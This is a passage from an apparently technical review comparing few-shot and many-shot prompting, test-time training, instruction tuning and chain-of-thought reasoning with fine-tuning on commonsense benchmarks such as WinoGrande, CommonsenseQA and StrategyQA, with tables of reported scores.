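ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions, is the nearest thing to a commonsense test. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* that Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on it rose sharply with the first few examples and then levelled off. They suggest that more examples are mostly redundant once the task is clear, as the Bayesian account of prompting would predict. Gopher's small gains from 64 examples on HellaSwag and PIQA fit the same pattern.

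On the bank requests, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B kept improving until the prompt held 50 to 70 examples for each of the 77 categories, or about 3,850 to 5,390 in all. The 70-billion-parameter model beat the smaller one when the prompt held fewer examples, but its lead shrank as the prompt grew, and its accuracy fell with the largest prompt. Shuffling the examples changed the smaller model's accuracy by two or three points.

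A model given many examples may still miss even a simple rule. In Andreakis and colleagues' test of compass directions, Gemma 3 1B didn't find the rule from 400 examples, 50 for each direction. The fine-tuned version trained on about 4,500 questions, so this comparison also used unequal numbers of examples.

### When extra examples hurt

Adding examples can also lower accuracy. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on classifying software requirements, with up to 160 examples in the prompt. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse with more. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B declined from the start.

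The selection method may have contributed to the drop. In these runs, the prompt included the examples whose wording was closest to the test sentence, so each increase added less relevant ones. Bertsch and colleagues saw no significant drop as they added examples, so adding more doesn't always hurt performance.

*Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) found that on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, models sometimes did better with no examples than with one, depending on the example.

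Experimenters can avoid most of this damage by trying several prompt lengths and keeping the best. With well-chosen examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 95% on one of the requirement datasets, against 94% for the best fine-tuned model. But if a prompted model performs best with 20 examples, the other 40,000 in a training set don't help it, while a fine-tuned model may continue to improve with them.

### Methods between prompting and tuning

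Test-time training uses the examples in a prompt to make a temporary change to the weights. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with ten examples per task. They removed one example, put the other nine in the prompt, and trained the model to give the missing answer. For examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_K, y_K)$, this produces the training tasks

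$$d_j = \big(\{(x_k, y_k)\}_{k \neq j},\; x_j,\; y_j\big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, K.$$

The researchers repeated this with the examples in different orders and trained a small set of LoRA matrices for each task. The model then answered the real questions with the examples still in its prompt.

| Method, ten examples per task | Average on BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|
| No examples | 40.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 50.5 |
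| Training on each example separately | 51.5 |
| Test-time training | 57.8 |

Training on the examples one by one was only a point better than putting them in the prompt. Training the model to use the examples together added 7.3 points over prompting with the same ten examples, so prompting had left some of their information unused.

The method raised accuracy by at least two points on 12 of the 27 tasks and lowered it by at least that much on two others. Bracket matching and a task about humorous changes to names gained the most, while accuracy on evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the method works best when a task follows a clear pattern that is unfamiliar from pretraining. WinoGrande's task is already familiar, so it may benefit less.

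*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) adjusts the model's representation of the examples in the prompt and leaves its weights fixed. It does about as well as test-time training on several sets of tasks, including BIG-Bench Hard. The method is a form of prompting if that term covers anything that leaves the weights fixed, but it is training if any optimization on the examples counts.

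With more data, fine-tuning can teach a model to use the examples in its prompt. Bornschein and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Gemma model on prompts that contained solved examples from the same task, and kept examples in the prompt at test time. With about 150 examples available, the models scored 67.5%, 78.7% and 81.8%, 9 to 17 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. With 30 examples, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than prompting, but the combined method beat both.

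The choice of examples during this training matters. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) trained four models on translation, writing database queries, and turning requests into formal commands. With randomly chosen examples in each training prompt, the models learned the task but stopped using the examples. If a closely related example appeared at test time, they did worse than models tuned without any examples. When every training prompt contained the most similar examples available, the models relied on them too much. They tended to copy answers and did badly on many questions with no close match.

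Malu and colleagues got the most reliable results by mixing random examples with ones similar to the question. Some training prompts held random examples, some held similar ones, and some held one similar example among random ones. They also added a few paraphrases of the question, with its correct answer. The model had to learn when an example was relevant and when to rely on its weights.

WinoGrande's paired sentences would be a hard test of this method, because the example most similar to a question may well be the other sentence in its pair, and copying that sentence's answer would be wrong.

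### What counts as prompting alone

Developers now train most models on large collections of tasks before release, so it has become hard to check whether a prompted chat assistant has already been trained on the test.

Google's FLAN was an early example of this instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets, each rewritten as instructions in about ten ways. To keep the evaluation fair, they grouped the datasets by type and, for each type they tested, trained a separate version without any datasets of that type.

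FLAN did much better than the original model on most kinds of task, but it beat that model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference. Wei and colleagues explain that many of these tests ask the model to finish a sentence or paragraph, which it already learned to do in pretraining, so an instruction adds little. This agrees with the evidence that answer format explains little of the gap on WinoGrande.

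T0, the model behind T-Few, had more mixed results. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced T0, reports that it often beat models many times its size. Its training data excluded HellaSwag, WinoGrande, COPA and StoryCloze. Without examples, T0 scored 94.7% on StoryCloze, 7 points above few-shot GPT-3, but only 33.7% on HellaSwag. General instruction tuning can therefore raise some commonsense scores considerably without training on the benchmark's own data.

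Leaving the tests out of training suited these experiments, but developers don't have to do the same. FLAN's datasets included HellaSwag and PIQA, so the version that Wei and colleagues tested on translation, for example, could train on both. Asking that version a HellaSwag question would look like zero-shot prompting, but the model would already have had task-specific training. Such data is easy to obtain. *HyperAdapt* (2025) uses Commonsense170K, a ready-made collection of training questions from eight tests, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and Social IQa.

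Hidden training data would make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model scores 65% on a test after pretraining and 90% after fine-tuning on that test, and its developer includes part of the training set in a general mixture, which raises the prompted score to 85%. An outside researcher would measure a gap of 5 points and might conclude that prompting had nearly caught up, although training on the test was worth 25. (These figures are invented.)

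Qwen3-8B gained 24 points on WinoGrande when Sood and Savelka fine-tuned it, so it probably hadn't had much effective training on those questions before. Its high prompted score on PIQA is harder to interpret, because either good pretraining or earlier training on PIQA could have produced it.

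## Whether written reasoning closes the gap

Most of the prompted models discussed so far had to answer immediately. With chain of thought, a model first writes out reasoning, then predicts the answer from text that includes that reasoning. The method takes extra computation for each question but no training. If prompted models fail mainly because they don't combine things they already know, chain of thought could help them catch up with fine-tuned ones.

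### Several facts or one judgement

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) took solved examples from each test, wrote out the reasoning behind each answer by hand, and used them as few-shot prompts. With these prompts, the largest PaLM scored 75.6% on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step yes-or-no questions, beating the previous single-model record of 69.4%. (The paper's table gives 77.8% for what appears to be the same experiment, against 68.6% without written reasoning.) On CommonsenseQA, PaLM gained only 1.8 points, to 79.9%, about five points below a fine-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters.

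One StrategyQA question is whether a pear would sink in water. A model can recall that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, compare that with water's density, and conclude that the pear floats. One CommonsenseQA question is where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and the options are a race track, populated areas, a desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The sample reasoning is that populated areas have a lot of people and the other places don't. This only restates the choice, and it is false on race days, when a race track also has a lot of people.

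A simple model shows why this matters. Let $p$ be the chance that the written reasoning is sound, $a$ the accuracy after sound reasoning and $b$ the accuracy after unsound reasoning. Overall accuracy is then

$$A = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

As an invented example, suppose a model gets 80% of questions right without reasoning, $a$ is 95% and $b$ is 20%. If its reasoning is sound 80% of the time ($p$ = 80%), writing it out leaves accuracy unchanged. Splitting the pear question into two easy steps can raise $p$ above 80%. For the question about Sammy, writing a sound reason takes the same judgement as picking the right option, so $p$ is unlikely to be much higher than the model's accuracy without reasoning.

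Results from other large models show the same contrast, with some losses on CommonsenseQA.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, direct | CommonsenseQA, with reasoning | StrategyQA, direct | StrategyQA, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (540 billion) | 78.1 | 79.9 | 68.6 | 77.8 |
| Codex | 82.3 | 77.9 | 67.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 79.5 | 73.5 | 65.9 | 65.4 |

The largest gains came on tasks where the model has to put facts together. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as a sentence about a soccer player catching a pass in an American football game. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, improved from 59.5% to 85.8% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. It scored 61.6% when it wrote only a row of dots first, so extra computation alone didn't explain the gain. It scored 63.0% when it wrote its reasoning after the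 answer, so seeing worked reasoning in the prompt wasn't enough, and the model had to write its own before answering.

SayCan, in which a model produces a sequence of robot actions to carry out a request, is the task closest to procedural reasoning. With written reasoning, PaLM's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.7%, meaning it got 13 more of the 120 requests right.

### Gains by type of task

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Written reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

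They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets, giving each model no solved examples and asking it either to answer immediately or to think step by step. The scores below for individual commonsense tests are averages over the 14 models, calculated from their results.

| Task | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbolic tasks | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Commonsense, all five tests | 74.8 | 75.7 |
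| StrategyQA | 68.7 | 73.0 |
| WinoGrande | 71.8 | 74.1 |
| PIQA | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Social IQa | 68.2 | 66.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.2 | 77.9 |

The gain of about one point on commonsense tests comes entirely from StrategyQA and WinoGrande. Ten of the 14 models improved on WinoGrande, by up to 7.3 points. Its questions, such as the surgeon sentence, often need a short chain of inference.

Sprague and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing a solution into planning and execution. Written reasoning mostly helps a model carry out steps and track the results, as in long arithmetic, but a commonsense question about where to find people has no calculation to carry out.

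Some of the apparent losses from written reasoning occur because the evaluation program fails to extract the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 74.9% to 68.5% when it reasoned first, but the program found no answer in 8.6% of those responses. Of the remaining responses, 74.9% were correct, so reasoning probably did not make this model less accurate.

The form of the reasoning also affects accuracy. In *IAO Prompting*, Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 break each question into smaller ones and state, for each, the relevant knowledge, how it would apply that knowledge and the result. Accuracy rose from 79.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 84.8% on CommonsenseQA, and from 73.2% to 76.3% on StrategyQA. They didn't test direct answers, so the structure may only have recovered accuracy that ordinary step-by-step reasoning had lost.

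### Solved examples and reasoning together

Sprague and colleagues also ran two of the commonsense tests with solved examples in the prompt, seven for CommonsenseQA and six for StrategyQA. The examples in the reasoning prompts included worked reasoning. The table averages nine of their models and leaves out Llama 2 7B, which fell to chance accuracy on CommonsenseQA when the prompt contained examples.

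| Test | Direct, no examples | Direct, with examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.1 | 80.2 | 78.8 | 81.1 |
| StrategyQA | 70.2 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 77.7 |

Accuracy with both examples and reasoning was 1.0 point higher than with neither on CommonsenseQA and 7.5 points higher on StrategyQA. Examples help partly by showing the model how to end its answer so that the program can find it.

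Written reasoning can hurt performance when a model has to learn a new rule from its examples. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of puzzles, such as grids of symbols that change according to a hidden pattern or sentences to translate into an artificial language. The examples showed inputs and outputs but no reasoning. Direct answers scored an average of 5.1 points higher than chain of thought, and the difference grew with more examples in the two datasets where the researchers varied their number.

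They suspected that the reasoning hurt accuracy partly by separating the examples from the answer. To test this, they had models recite one to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number between 50 and 400 before answering. This irrelevant text put roughly 150 to 1,200 tokens between the examples and the answer. Accuracy generally fell as the filler grew longer, although it contained no reasoning that could mislead the model.

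In a second test, Zheng and colleagues moved a model's written reasoning from after the examples to before them. Accuracy improved substantially but stayed below that of direct answers. On two of the puzzle sets, filler text lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, so the distance between the examples and the answer can't be the only problem.

The other problem was that the models often stated the wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, a translation task, they inferred the right rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet with chain of thought they gave the right answer in 16.7%. They had evidently picked up some of the pattern from the examples without being able to describe it.

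Few-shot prompts for commonsense tests are less exposed to this, because their examples contain no hidden rule that the model must state, and the worked reasoning shows it what to write. But a prompted model that writes out its reasoning may make poorer use of any test writers' habits that the examples reveal, which are part of what fine-tuning teaches.

### Models trained to reason before answering

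Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write long reasoning by default, often with a switch that turns it off. Researchers can therefore compare the same model with and without this reasoning, but the evidence on everyday knowledge is mixed.

*PerSo* (2026) tests models' judgements about people in conversations where one person tries to persuade another. With thinking on, the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3.5 rose from 41.0% to 48.75% at identifying emotions, and the 35-billion-parameter version rose from 35.75% to 41.25%. All three sizes tested got worse at identifying intentions with thinking on, and the 35-billion-parameter version fell from 73.75% to 66.5%. *PerSo* suggests that thinking helps when the text only hints at the answer. The scores appear to be based on 400 questions. If so, changes of five to eight points are not far outside sampling error. *STEPBENCH*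 found only small gains from thinking on ordering steps.

Written reasoning helps more clearly when a question requires recalling and combining facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy improved by 21.3% on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, and by 50.3% on FRAMES, whose questions combine several. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the improvements were 9.8% and 15.9%. These tests cover encyclopedic facts rather than common sense, but the pattern matches the difference between CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA.

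Turning thinking off may not remove all reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines models that still reason through a question in their visible answer after the user has disabled thinking. When this happens, comparing results with thinking on and off understates how much reasoning contributes.

Solved examples seem to help reasoning models less than other models, and sometimes they hurt. In Anika and Miah's recipe test, examples lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, the only model tested that reasoned in writing. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of character-level tasks, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off than on when its prompt contained one example. On three of Zheng and colleagues' puzzle sets, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, averaged 26.5% by answering directly, using about a thirteenth as many tokens. None of these tasks closely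 resembles WinoGrande, so the results don't show whether examples would help a reasoning model there.

### Where prompting has caught up

On one commonsense test, the Persian PerCoR, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 clearly beat fine-tuned models without examples in its prompt, though DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did not. But o3 also differs from the fine-tuned models in other ways, so it might have won without reasoning.

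Sprague and colleagues' results for GPT-4o give a useful comparison on four of the standard English tests, although OpenAI didn't train GPT-4o to reason at length before answering. The last column shows the highest score by a fine-tuned model among the studies discussed in earlier sections.

| Test | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, with reasoning | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 95.5 | 95.9 | 92.1 (Qwen3-8B) |
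| CommonsenseQA | 87.3 | 86.5 | 85.3 (T5, with added facts) |
| Social IQa | 81.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 (UNICORN) |
| WinoGrande | 86.5 | 89.7 | 96.1 (ST-MoE) |

By 2024, prompted GPT-4o had passed these tuned models on PIQA and CommonsenseQA and come within two points of them on Social IQa. It did about as well on all three when it answered directly, so written reasoning contributed almost nothing. Better pretraining is one likely cause, and hidden training on the tests is another, which Sprague and colleagues didn't rule out.

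WinoGrande is again the exception. Reasoning narrowed the gap between GPT-4o and ST-MoE by about a third, from 9.6 points to 6.4. A current reasoning model may well have closed the rest.

### Tuning on written reasoning

Researchers can also train a model to write reasoning. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), Magister, Mallinson and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 this way. They gave each training question and its answer to a much larger model, PaLM or GPT-3, which wrote the steps between them. They discarded reasoning that still ended in a wrong answer and trained T5 to write the remaining reasoning, followed by the answer.

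On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, training on PaLM's reasoning raised accuracy from 8.1% to 22.0%. The results on StrategyQA were much weaker.

| What T5 trained on | StrategyQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 68.1 |
| Reasoning supplied with the dataset | 72.0 |
| Reasoning written by PaLM | 67.2 |
| Reasoning written by GPT-3 | 63.8 |

Only the dataset's own reasoning improved accuracy, and reasoning from the larger models lowered it. The paper's text attributes the rise to 72.0% to the smaller, machine-written set, but its table doesn't support that. The scores are consistent with a test set of 207 questions, so the gain amounts to eight more correct answers, well within sampling error.

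Magister and colleagues suggest that T5 lacked the facts StrategyQA requires. Learning to write "the density of a pear is" doesn't help a model that can't supply the number. The missing facts would also explain why PaLM, with about 50 times as many parameters, scored higher on this test from prompting alone (77.8%) than T5 did after being fine-tuned to write out its reasoning.

Training can still improve a model that already reasons. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the practical plans written by the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B. That model could already write out its reasoning before the training, so reasoning alone had not brought out everything it could do.
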